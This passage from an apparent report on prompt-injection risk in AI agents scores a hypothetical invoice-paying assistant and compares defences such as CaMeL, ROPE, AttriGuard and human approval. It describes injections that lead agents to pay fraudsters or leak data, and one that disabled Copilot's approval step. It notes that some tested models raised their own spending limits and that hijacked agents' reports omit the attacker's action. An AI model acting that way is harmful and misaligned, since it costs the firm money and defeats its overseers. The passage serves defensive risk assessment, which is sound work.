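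Krisper also repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably fall in the highest frequency category, but the ten-pound spill would have a higher severity and so a higher overall rating. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much.

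Cox's most serious warning concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. For these, a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a simple relationship:

frequency = z − severity

Suppose z is 0.75 and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, and the matrix rates it medium because only its frequency is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, and the matrix rates it low. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.065 for the first hazard and 0.14 for the second, so the "low" risk is more than twice as large as the "medium" one.

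Prompt injection seems to fit this pattern, because the attacks on DeepSeek Harness produced a harmless phrase far more often than a sensitive tool call. Cox's warning about risk matrices therefore applies most strongly when an organisation scores many small injection risks alongside a few disastrous ones.

The warning may matter less in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues tested it on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Some risks in the matrix's "low" category were 1,000 times larger than others, so the matrix does discard a lot of information. But every risk rated medium was larger than every risk rated low. They found reversals only after adding invented hazards that followed the same trend. They advise against abandoning matrices and suggest using them to inform decisions,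 but not to determine them.

That is reasonable advice for prompt injection too. An agent with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4 comes near the top of the list however the ranks are numbered. The invoice assistant's score of 10 against a limit of 9 depends far more on the numbering, and a firm should not ban or approve a system because of that one point. Wolters Kluwer suggests that people debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 should instead work out how an accident could happen and whether the critical controls are reliable.

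### Scoring in pounds

Krisper's alternative is to leave out the ranks and estimate probabilities and losses directly. For the invoice assistant, suppose the three kinds of successful attack cost £5,000, £100,000 and £2 million, in the same proportions as before. The average cost of a success is

0.6 × £5,000 + 0.3 × £100,000 + 0.1 × £2,000,000 = £233,000

Multiplying this by the expected number of successes gives the average yearly loss. The table assumes 100 independent hostile emails a year.

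| Success rate per email | Average yearly loss | Chance of any success | Chance of at least one £2 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £2,330 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | £23,300 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1% | £233,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

The firm can now compare the risk with the benefit. If the assistant saves £60,000 of staff time a year, it is worth having on average at a success rate of 0.1% but not at 1%. A safer model that reduces the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% saves about £21,000 a year on average, although a catastrophe scores 5 on the five-point scale at either rate.

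An average is not enough, because a 1% chance of losing £2 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of £20,000. A large company might treat them alike, but a small one could survive only the second. The board can also set a separate limit on large losses, such as no more than a 0.5% chance per year of losing over £1 million. At a success rate of 0.1%, the assistant would exceed that limit even though it pays for itself on average.

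Krisper's full method uses a plausible range for each estimate instead of a single figure. A computer draws values from the ranges many times and calculates the loss each time. The results form a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount, and the organisation compares this curve with its appetite.

Using a range instead of a single guess can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the success rate is 0.1% and the firm thinks 10, 100 or 1,000 hostile emails a year are equally likely. The chance of a £2 million loss is then 0.1%, 1.0% or 9.5%, which averages 3.5%. A firm that used only its middle guess would have put the chance at 1.0%.

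This method still depends on guesses, and a figure such as £23,300 looks more exact than it is. It also requires a price for harms such as lost trust or the exposure of medical records, which some organisations will reasonably refuse to set. But its guesses are easier to question than a likelihood score of 2. Someone who thinks the firm will receive 1,000 hostile emails can enter that number and see how the result changes.

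### When the score stays within appetite

The invoice assistant scores above its firm's risk appetite because it reads strangers' messages, it can lose a lot of money, and the firm will not accept a score of 10. Changing any one of these can bring the score within appetite.

If an assistant reads little untrusted content, with only five hostile messages a year and a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in a year is 4.9%. A catastrophic outcome would then score 5, well within the limit. But the firm has to count everything the assistant retrieves, including forwarded emails and documents that suppliers have edited. A determined insider could also make more than five attempts in a morning.

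*ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee) describes software that applies GovTech's framework. A language model proposes the scores, and people check and edit them. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a chatbot that could only converse and read files had a few risks, all with low impact and likelihood. A customer service chatbot that carried out transactions and handled sensitive data had many more risks, and they were more serious.

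The fact-checker shows that read-only access alone may not keep the risk low. It could not change anything, but GovTech still gave web injection an impact of 4 because the tool read the open web and its purpose was to tell people what to believe. A summariser whose mistakes waste a few minutes of someone's time would have an impact of 1 and could never score more than 5, but the accounts manager's summariser would score higher if the manager relied on it to approve payments.

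**A high appetite** can also make the risk acceptable. If the firm raised its limit from 9 to 10, the permitted yearly chance of a catastrophe would rise from under 5% to as much as 20%. With 100 hostile emails a year, each email's chance of success would then have to be below 1 in 449 instead of 1 in 1,950. A start-up that expects large gains from automation might knowingly take that risk, but a board may not realise that raising its limit by one point out of 25 quadruples the permitted chance of losing more than £1 million.

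## Which measures lower the score, and by how much?

The firm can lower the invoice assistant's score by making successful injections less likely or by limiting what they can do. Training the model, marking untrusted text and running a detector reduce the likelihood but leave the impact at 5, because an attacker who gets past them can still empty the firm's account. To reduce the impact, the firm needs limits that hold whatever the model outputs. David C advises developers to focus more on such limits than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

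### Limits the model cannot change

The "maximum completed effect", a term from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), helps in rating impact. It is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make another independent decision. An assistant that can pay any account could empty the firm's bank account. If the bank requires a director's approval for payments above £5,000, the assistant could still make a long series of £5,000 payments, so the firm also needs a limit on the total.

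The simplest measure is to remove tools the assistant doesn't need. An assistant that only pays invoices does not need to send email or search staff files, and without those tools an injection can't make it do either. The firm has to keep checking what the remaining tools can do, because an update can add new abilities. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that later gains the ability to change data, and recommends blocking the new ability until someone has reviewed it.

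Narrow, short-lived credentials reduce the damage if an attacker steals a token or uses the agent to reach another system. In the Amazon Bedrock attack described earlier, credentials with broad permissions exposed every other agent in the account. A token that works for one service and expires in minutes would have exposed far less. But narrow credentials don't stop an agent that pays invoices from paying a false one, because its token has to allow payments. Responders also need separate controls for stopping an agent and cancelling its tokens, since a stopped agent's tokens may still be valid and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way.

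Spending limits reduce impact directly, provided the assistant can't raise them, as some models did in the tests mentioned earlier. OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for payments means at the bank or payment service. A limit on the amount can still allow other kinds of harm. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and price are within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for.

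Blocking outbound traffic to all but approved destinations makes data theft much harder. This helps most for an agent with a command line, because a command can send data out without using any of the tools the developer has restricted. It would help less for the invoice assistant, because the attacker can still receive money, and a short secret in the payment reference, through the approved payment service.

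Organisations can also make some actions reversible. The software can move deleted files to a bin and hold payments for a day. This lowers the impact only if somebody notices the problem in time. It doesn't help with stolen data, because the theft can't be undone.

### Giving a stranger's text a stranger's privileges

David C's rule, which came from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. Under this rule, a firm's assistant that is reading a stranger's email should not be able to make payments.

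The firm could follow this rule by splitting the assistant in two. The first part has no tools. It reads the email and fills in a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. The second part can make payments, but it reads only the form, the firm's purchase orders and its register of suppliers' bank accounts. The form must not have a box for free text, or the first part could pass the attacker's instructions to the second. An attacker could still put a false amount on the form, so the second part should compare it with the purchase order. Invoices without a purchase order would go to a person, so the assistant would save less time.

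Meta, in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), proposes a less strict test. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should act only under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions.

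Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages an inbox. The assistant can keep B and C if it reads only messages from trusted senders, or A and C if it runs in a test environment without real data. It can also keep A and B if it sends messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can sometimes change which properties it has during a session, for instance by reading the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

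The invoice assistant has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. The rule is a good way to find dangerous designs early, but it gives only a yes or no. An assistant that can pay £50 a year fails the rule just as one that can pay £5 million does, although the first might be well within a firm's risk appetite. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

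### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

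1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and picks out the address. Its answer must have the form of an email address.
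4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, and therefore treats it as untrusted.
5. Before running the sending tool, the interpreter checks a policy on who may receive messages. If the address is not a trusted one, it can ask the user to approve the message.

The planning model never reads the email, so a malicious instruction in it cannot add a step to the program. Willison suggested a similar pair of models in 2023, but without a record of where each value came from. In that design, an attacker could have made the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the software would have sent the message there. For the invoice assistant, CaMeL would record that the account number came from an email, and the firm's policy could block any payment to an account not in its supplier register.

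*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the protection and its drawbacks on 57 of AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks. In the attack, a language model rewrote each injection six times, with each version's success rate as its only feedback.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
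|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but it lowered the agents' task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points. On Claude-Haiku-4.5, the risk it removed was small, and the agent lost almost half its usefulness. He et al. measured a smaller loss of about 20%, but found that CaMeL used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which makes each task more expensive.

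The loss can be larger when a task is less predictable. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to change its plan as it learns more, and CaMeL completed no tasks. The planning model has to write its program before the data has been read, so it struggles with a request such as "follow John's instructions", where the next step depends on what John wrote.

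CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions run and where their values came from, but not whether the text passing through them is true. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the email's author can still influence what the summary says. All the successful attacks on CaMeL in the table came from the travel tasks, and none from banking or messaging. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks succeeds if the agent's reply recommends a certain hotel, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

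The guarantee also depends on someone writing correct policies and keeping them up to date. CaMeL's developers list this among its limitations, along with the burden on users who must approve exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is wary of any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### Six patterns for safer agents

CaMeL is one example of a more general approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent for a limited job. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

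| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the attacker can write the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
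| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, which reads the untrusted text | Any text that the second model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads any data, as in CaMeL | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text, such as the user's prompt, once the model no longer needs it | Anything that depends on the text that remains |

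In one example of the map-reduce pattern, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounting department. In a simple design, instructions in one hostile file could cause the agent to collect other files and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is an invoice. Another model then emails the files marked "yes". The attacker can at most get a file marked as an invoice, which they could also do by sending an invoice.

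The patterns protect an agent best when its job needs very little information from the untrusted text. They work well when the answer is a single yes or no. Paying an invoice is harder to protect because the payment needs an amount and an account number, and a model that can return any account number can return the fraudster's.

### Defences from 2026

Several newer defences try to keep the agent more flexible than CaMeL does. ROPE, from August 2026, lets the agent change its plan and checks only the sensitive values in its tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the task begins, a language model reads the user's request and decides where each of these values may come from. The permitted sources can include the request, a sender whom the user named and the mail system has verified, and the user's protected records. Ordinary software then tracks the origin of everything the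 agent reads. If the agent proposes a payment, the software looks for the account number in the permitted sources and blocks the payment if it isn't there.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 46.7% to 36.7%. With DRIFT, the strongest of the other defences overall, the agent completed only 18.3%. The adaptive attack from *AutoDojo* had a negligible effect on ROPE, and attacks that spread an instruction over several steps never succeeded. These are strong results, though the same research group developed both ROPE and the adaptive attack. The attack's six rewrites are also far fewer than the hundreds of attempts that Nasr and colleagues allowed in the tests described earlier.

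In an example from Ma, Xiao and colleagues that closely resembles the invoice assistant, a user asks an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appears only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE refuses the payment even though the bill is genuine. The same problem accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call. If a firm kept its suppliers' account numbers in a protected register, ROPE could accept them from there, and a person would need to handle only new suppliers.

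ROPE's running cost comes mostly from the model that sets the rules for each task, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in the researchers' tests. When they tried cheaper models, up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded because those models sometimes set rules that were too loose. Preventing the model from loosening the default rules cut the rate to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of the tasks with a cheaper model.

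AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, tests whether a tool call depends on instructions in the untrusted text. It reruns the agent with a version of the text that keeps the facts but weakens anything that could act as a command. If the proposed call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard blocks it. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, and the agent lost about 3% of its usefulness while using about twice as many tokens. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defence and many attempts succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

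AttriGuard reduces usefulness much less than CaMeL does, but it provides no guarantee. It also isn't designed to stop attacks in the case described earlier, where the user lets outside content decide what the agent does. For example, if the firm tells its assistant to pay whichever account an invoice names, a fraudster only has to write a different account number to divert the payment.

Wen and colleagues use separation instead. In AgentSys, a main agent gives each tool call to a worker with its own context, and the worker can return only an answer in a fixed format, so an injection never enters the main agent's memory. On AgentDojo, 0.78% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence. Separation without the additional checks in AgentSys let 2.19% of attacks succeed. Wen and colleagues report that the defence also remained effective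 against adaptive attackers. However, the fixed format doesn't ensure that a value is right, so a worker could still return a fraudster's account number.

Argus works below the agent, in the core of the Linux operating system. It compares what the agent's programs do with what the user requested, and stops any operation that does not fit. The agent then gets an explanation and can try another way to finish the task. Argus blocked 74.1% of attacks on average across four models, with a range of 61.1% to 100%, and kept at least 96.8% of the agents' usefulness. Kashyap and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how Argus works and test adaptive attacks separately, by type of bypass.

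Argus blocks three-quarters of attacks, which is too few to rely on it alone, but it would be useful for agents that run commands. In the GitHub Copilot attack, an injection turned off the approval step inside Copilot, but a check in the operating system would still have applied. Argus would probably help the invoice assistant less, because a false payment can look much like a genuine one at the operating-system level.

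A firm can also reduce the risk by giving more precise instructions, which requires no new software spending. Ma, Li and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 79.2% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and in 60.5% when the user named the action but left out a detail, as in "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt". When the user specified everything, the rate was 32.3%. The tasks also differed in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Users who have to type every account number may also save little effort by having the system make the payment.

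### Human approval

A person can stop attacks that no automatic check would recognise. An accounts manager may know that a supplier has not changed banks, or that the firm never ordered the goods. Many firms already require a second person to approve large payments, so human approval also fits their existing controls.

The value of human approval depends on what the person has to review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that checking an assistant's emails is a fairly small burden on a desktop computer, where users expect to see what they are about to send, but a larger one through a voice interface. A vigilant user would stop many attacks but could still miss data hidden in invisible characters. Approval is less effective for an assistant that manages files with typed commands, because most users would not understand the commands and an attacker could make a harmful one look safe.

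People also get tired. Willison says that users constantly asked for approval can start saying yes to everything, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. Suppose the firm with the invoice assistant pays 10,000 invoices a year, and the assistant is hijacked and proposes one false payment. Someone who approves every payment has to spot one bad request among 10,000. If the assistant needs approval only for accounts the firm has not paid before, and there are 300 of those, the reviewer has to spot one in 300 and has time to telephone the supplier each time.

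The reviewer must also see what the software is about to do. In the WhatsApp attack, the stolen messages were outside the visible part of the approval box, and Lee and colleagues found that a hijacked agent's report often leaves out the attacker's action. The approval screen should therefore take the account number and amount directly from the tool call rather than from a summary written by the model. OpenAI also recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the system it affects and the destination, instead of only the name of a familiar service.

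### Monitoring

Monitoring is most useful against attackers who need several tries. David C expects an attacker will usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. An alert after the third attempt to pay an unknown account could let the firm stop the assistant before a fourth succeeds, which lowers the likelihood of a loss.

Monitoring can't do this if the first attempt works, or if the attacker has practised on another copy of the same product. It can then only limit the damage. It may stop the second false payment, and the first too if the bank is still holding it. The records have to come from the software that runs the tools, not from the agent's report. They should show who started the task, which call the agent made, where the money or data went and who approved it. Even a good record may not trigger an alarm, as the earlier procurement agent example showed.

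### Rescoring the invoice assistant

We can now rescore the invoice assistant with each measure in place. As before, the firm uses the British scales over one year and accepts scores up to 9. Suppose it receives 100 hostile emails a year, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, which gives a likelihood of 4. The impact is 5, so the starting score is 20.

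This score counts every successful attack as the worst possible one, which was the harshest of the four methods in the previous section. It is a good test for safeguards because any combination of them that passes under this method would also pass under the other three.

The ratings below are illustrative judgements, not measurements. "New accounts" means accounts the firm has not paid before. The limits cover a whole year, and the bank enforces them. The ratings assume that the firm would recover any money the assistant wrongly sent to a genuine supplier.

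| Measure | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Remove the email and file tools and block other outbound traffic | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Use a short-lived token that works only for payments | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| A person approves new accounts and catches half the false requests | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| A person approves new accounts and catches 90% of the false requests | 2 | 5 | 10 |
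| Software allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Limit payments to new accounts to £150,000 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Limit payments to new accounts to £45,000 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| £150,000 limit, and a person who catches half the false requests | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| £150,000 limit, and the supplier register check | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Removing the other tools and shortening the token's lifetime leave the score at 20, because the assistant can still pay a fraudster more than £1 million. Both are worth doing because they protect the firm's data and its other systems, which would have their own scores.

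Approval lowers the likelihood score. If the reviewer catches half the false requests, each hostile email's chance of success falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the yearly chance of a loss falls from 63% to 39%. If the reviewer catches 90%, the yearly chance is 9.5%. Without a spending limit, the reviewer would have to catch about 95% to bring the likelihood score down to 1. A firm is unlikely to know its reviewers' catch rate, but could estimate it by occasionally adding a harmless fake request to the queue.

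The register check also lowers likelihood, because an account number that appears only in an email can't receive a payment. Likelihood is 2 rather than 1 because the firm might set up the check wrongly, or a fraudster might persuade an employee to add a false account to the register. If a false account were added, nothing would limit the payments to it, so the impact stays at 5. The published tests don't justify a likelihood of 1 either. No attack succeeded in AutoDojo's 144 banking cases against CaMeL on any of the five models, but 144 cases are far too few to show that the success rate is below the required 1 in 1,950.

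Spending limits lower impact, and the £45,000 limit is the only single measure in the table that brings the score to 9 or below. It also requires a person to handle most payments to new suppliers. The firm can raise the limit to £150,000 if it adds either the register check or a reviewer who catches at least half the false requests. With a reviewer who catches 90%, even a £900,000 limit would score 8 (2 × 4), but few boards would knowingly accept up to a one-in-five chance of losing that much in a year.

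The firm should therefore compare the combinations in pounds as well. With the £45,000 limit alone, the average loss is at most 63% of £45,000, or about £28,500 a year. With the £150,000 limit and the reviewer who catches half the false requests, it could be as high as 39.4% of £150,000, or about £59,000 a year. In the earlier example the assistant saved £60,000 of staff time a year, so the second combination could wipe out almost all of that saving, even though it scores only one point more than the first.

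## How is the risk ranked against others, and who may accept what remains?

The invoice assistant's risk score started at 20 against a limit of 9, and several combinations of safeguards brought the score within the limit. Someone still has to choose a combination, decide whether the money would be better spent on another risk, and take responsibility for the remaining risk. DSIT lists four responses to a risk, which are to avoid, limit, transfer or accept it.

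### The four responses

A firm avoids a risk by giving up the activity that causes it. DSIT considers this suitable when both the possible impact and the cost of reducing the risk are too high. The manufacturing firm could remove the payment tool and have the assistant prepare each payment for an employee to make. A hijacked assistant could no longer move money, but the employee might still trust a false account number on the prepared payment, which would leave the firm with the ordinary risk of invoice fraud.

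Limiting the risk means keeping the tool but restricting it, for example with the £150,000 cap and the supplier register check. DSIT describes this as a blend of acceptance and avoidance. The firm gives up large automatic payments to new suppliers and accepts the chance of a smaller loss.

Transferring the risk moves some of the cost to an insurer or a supplier. Accepting it means acknowledging the possible loss and doing nothing more to reduce it, which DSIT considers appropriate when the risk is within the organisation's tolerance. A manager therefore can't sign off a risk that scores 20 when the limit is lower. The board could raise the limit, but the new limit would apply to every other system the organisation scores.

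Whichever response the firm chooses, it also needs a plan for what to do if an attack succeeds. DSIT calls this kind of planning an important option that teams often overlook. The firm has a better chance of stopping a payment if it has already decided who will phone the bank and who will cancel the assistant's tokens.

### What insurers will pay for

Until recently, insurers covered many AI-related losses under ordinary policies because nothing in those policies excluded them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US policy forms introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion applies to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so it would matter more for an agent that controls machinery than for one that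 pays invoices.

Cyber insurance is more likely to cover prompt injection. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. But a policy may require "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and a hijacked agent has authorised access. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of wording that insurers and customers could dispute. The insurer Chubb's list of questions for brokers includes whether a client's cyber policy responds to prompt injection, so buyers should not assume that it does. Cowbell, which sells cover for AI-driven incidents, states in *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* that many older cyber policies don't mention such incidents.

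A false payment might instead fall under a crime policy. If that policy covers payments that employees are tricked into making, the insurer could argue that the fraudster tricked only the software. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, including payment fraud and a data breach, and reported that each involves different policies. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that their report does not specify which policy pays for which loss. Fenwick warns that exclusions in several policies can overlap and leave a loss uncovered.

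Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these positions, 52.7% claimed to cover the threat, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% excluded it. The 52.7% probably overstates real cover, because the researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. No product expressly covered or excluded the lethal trifecta. The researchers conclude that buying AI cover is no substitute for fixing the design.

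Insurers are also changing their policy wording quickly. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policies, and that companies are unsure whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker. Beazley has since added wording about attackers who use AI. *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this wording leaves open questions about a client's own use of AI, which is the relevant case for an invoice assistant. A week later Beazley added cover for regulatory penalties and for voluntary shutdowns of AI systems, according to *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026). The shutdown cover could help a firm that switches off an agent it suspects has been hijacked.

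Some insurers also set lower caps, called sublimits, for particular AI losses. The broker Assured (2026) disputes a *Financial Times* report that presented this as a narrowing of cover, and argues that sublimits make it clearer what a policy includes. Even if they do, a low sublimit can leave the firm's risk score unchanged. If the invoice assistant loses £2 million and the insurer pays £1.5 million, the firm bears £500,000, which has an impact of 4 on the British scale. With a likelihood of 2, the score falls from 10 to 8, which is within the firm's limit. If a sublimit restricts the payment to £250,000, the firm bears £1.75 million and the score stays at 10.

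Insurance also works best for rare losses. In the earlier calculation, a 1% success rate gave the firm an average loss of £233,000 a year. An insurer that understood the risk would charge more than that, so the firm would do better to reduce the success rate first and then insure the remaining risk.

### What a supplier's contract can transfer

A firm whose AI assistant is hijacked may recover little of its loss from the supplier. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often based on the fees the customer has paid. If the firm pays £12,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most £12,000 of a £2 million loss, even if the supplier was at fault.

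Some AI suppliers offer customers stronger guarantees of a model's performance, backed by an insurer such as Munich Re. Leung and colleagues describe Munich Re's product as aimed mainly at model drift, where a model becomes less accurate as the data it receives changes. A hijacked model may be as accurate as ever, so a buyer would want the contract to name prompt injection. Even generous terms transfer only the financial loss, because neither a supplier nor an insurer can make leaked contracts confidential again.

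### Ordering risks with equal scores

The firm probably has other risks with the same score as its assistant. The next table uses three invented risks that each score 10. The treatment for the assistant is a safer model that reduces the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1%, which cuts the yearly chance of a £2 million loss from 9.5% to 1%. The treatments for the other two risks each halve the chance of a loss.

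| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Chance and size of loss | Can the firm undo the harm? | Time before the harm is done | Yearly cost of treatment | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked assistant pays a fraudster | 2 × 5 | 9.5% chance of £2 million | Rarely | Minutes | £10,000 | £170,000 |
| Fire destroys the warehouse | 2 × 5 | 6% chance of £2 million | Over several months | Hours | £40,000 | £60,000 |
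| Staff enter orders wrongly | 5 × 2 | 90% chance of £30,000 | Usually | Days | £15,000 | £13,500 |

The assistant's risk ranks first when the firm considers the cost of treatment, because each pound it spends prevents £17 of average loss, compared with £1.50 for the fire. Correcting the order errors costs more than it saves, so the firm might reasonably accept that risk.

Reversibility is another reason to treat the assistant before the order errors, since the firm can usually correct a wrong order but may never recover a stolen payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also advise putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices for agents mature. But if the firm's £2 million estimate already allows for what the bank could recover, it includes some of the effect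 of reversibility, which the firm shouldn't count twice.

How quickly the harm occurs affects which treatment will work. A weekly check can catch wrong orders before they cost much, but an assistant can make many payments before anyone reads an alert. The firm therefore needs a control that acts before each payment, such as a payment limit at the bank.

The firm should also count how many of its systems share the weakness. If it runs three other agents on the same model, one injection might hijack all four, whereas a fire in one warehouse doesn't make a fire in a warehouse in another town more likely. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few model suppliers the only new insurance problem among the boundary cases they studied, because one supplier's failure could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. A shared weakness can also be cheaper to treat, since one safeguard between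 the model and its tools could protect all four agents.

### First on OWASP's list

OWASP's 2026 ranking of weaknesses in language-model applications puts prompt injection first. David C cites OWASP's ranking to show that such attacks are a recognised problem, but it doesn't settle where prompt injection belongs on a firm's own list of risks. Prompt injection has the same OWASP rank for a text-only summariser as for an assistant that can empty a bank account, although the summariser might score 1 and the assistant 20. OWASP also compares AI weaknesses only with each other, so its ranking can't help the firm choose between a safer model and a sprinkler system.

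A local ranking can be quite different from OWASP's. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, includes a survey of people in government departments and agencies. Seven of the 12 respondents were very concerned about staff using unapproved AI tools, while at most one was very concerned about prompt injection or jailbreaking. This doesn't show that OWASP is wrong, because only 12 of the 77 people invited responded, and the survey measured concern rather than risk. Most of these organisations were also at an early stage with AI, so they may not have deployed agents that could be hijacked.

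OWASP's list is still useful for checking that an assessment hasn't missed a type of attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for this purpose, but warn that the 2025 edition and a similar catalogue from the research organisation MITRE focus on weaknesses in language models. Both may leave out attacks specific to agents.

### What governments advise

David C thinks a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This leaves the decision to the organisation, so a firm with a high risk appetite could follow his advice and still run a payment agent. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and advises them to prefer suppliers who understand how their products reduce it.

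The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including the US agency CISA, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An assistant that can pay any account meets neither condition, whatever the firm's appetite. Even with a £45,000 limit, paying strangers' invoices would be hard to call low-risk. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

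The two positions are closer than they look, since the UK centre that published David C's post also co-wrote the joint guidance. That guidance is a sensible default for an organisation that has not assessed its own agents. A blanket rule is less useful after an assessment, because a well-designed limit can make a dangerous task tolerable. The agencies partly allow for this by recommending that organisations start with low-risk tasks and increase an agent's access and autonomy in stages.

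GovTech Singapore's framework, described earlier, has no general ban on risky tasks and leaves both the thresholds and the final judgement to each organisation. Ireland's NCSC-IE takes a similar position but puts more emphasis on timing. It fully supports the use of AI in public services, but wants each body to identify its important assets and local threats, and settle roles and policies, before connecting AI to its systems.

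Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life. According to NCSC-IE's summary, they must also be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, a description that fits prompt injection well. The Act counts tools that screen job applicants as high-risk, so Article 15 would probably cover the CV-scoring system in David C's example, but probably not an assistant that only pays invoices. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so what counts as "appropriate" is open to argument.

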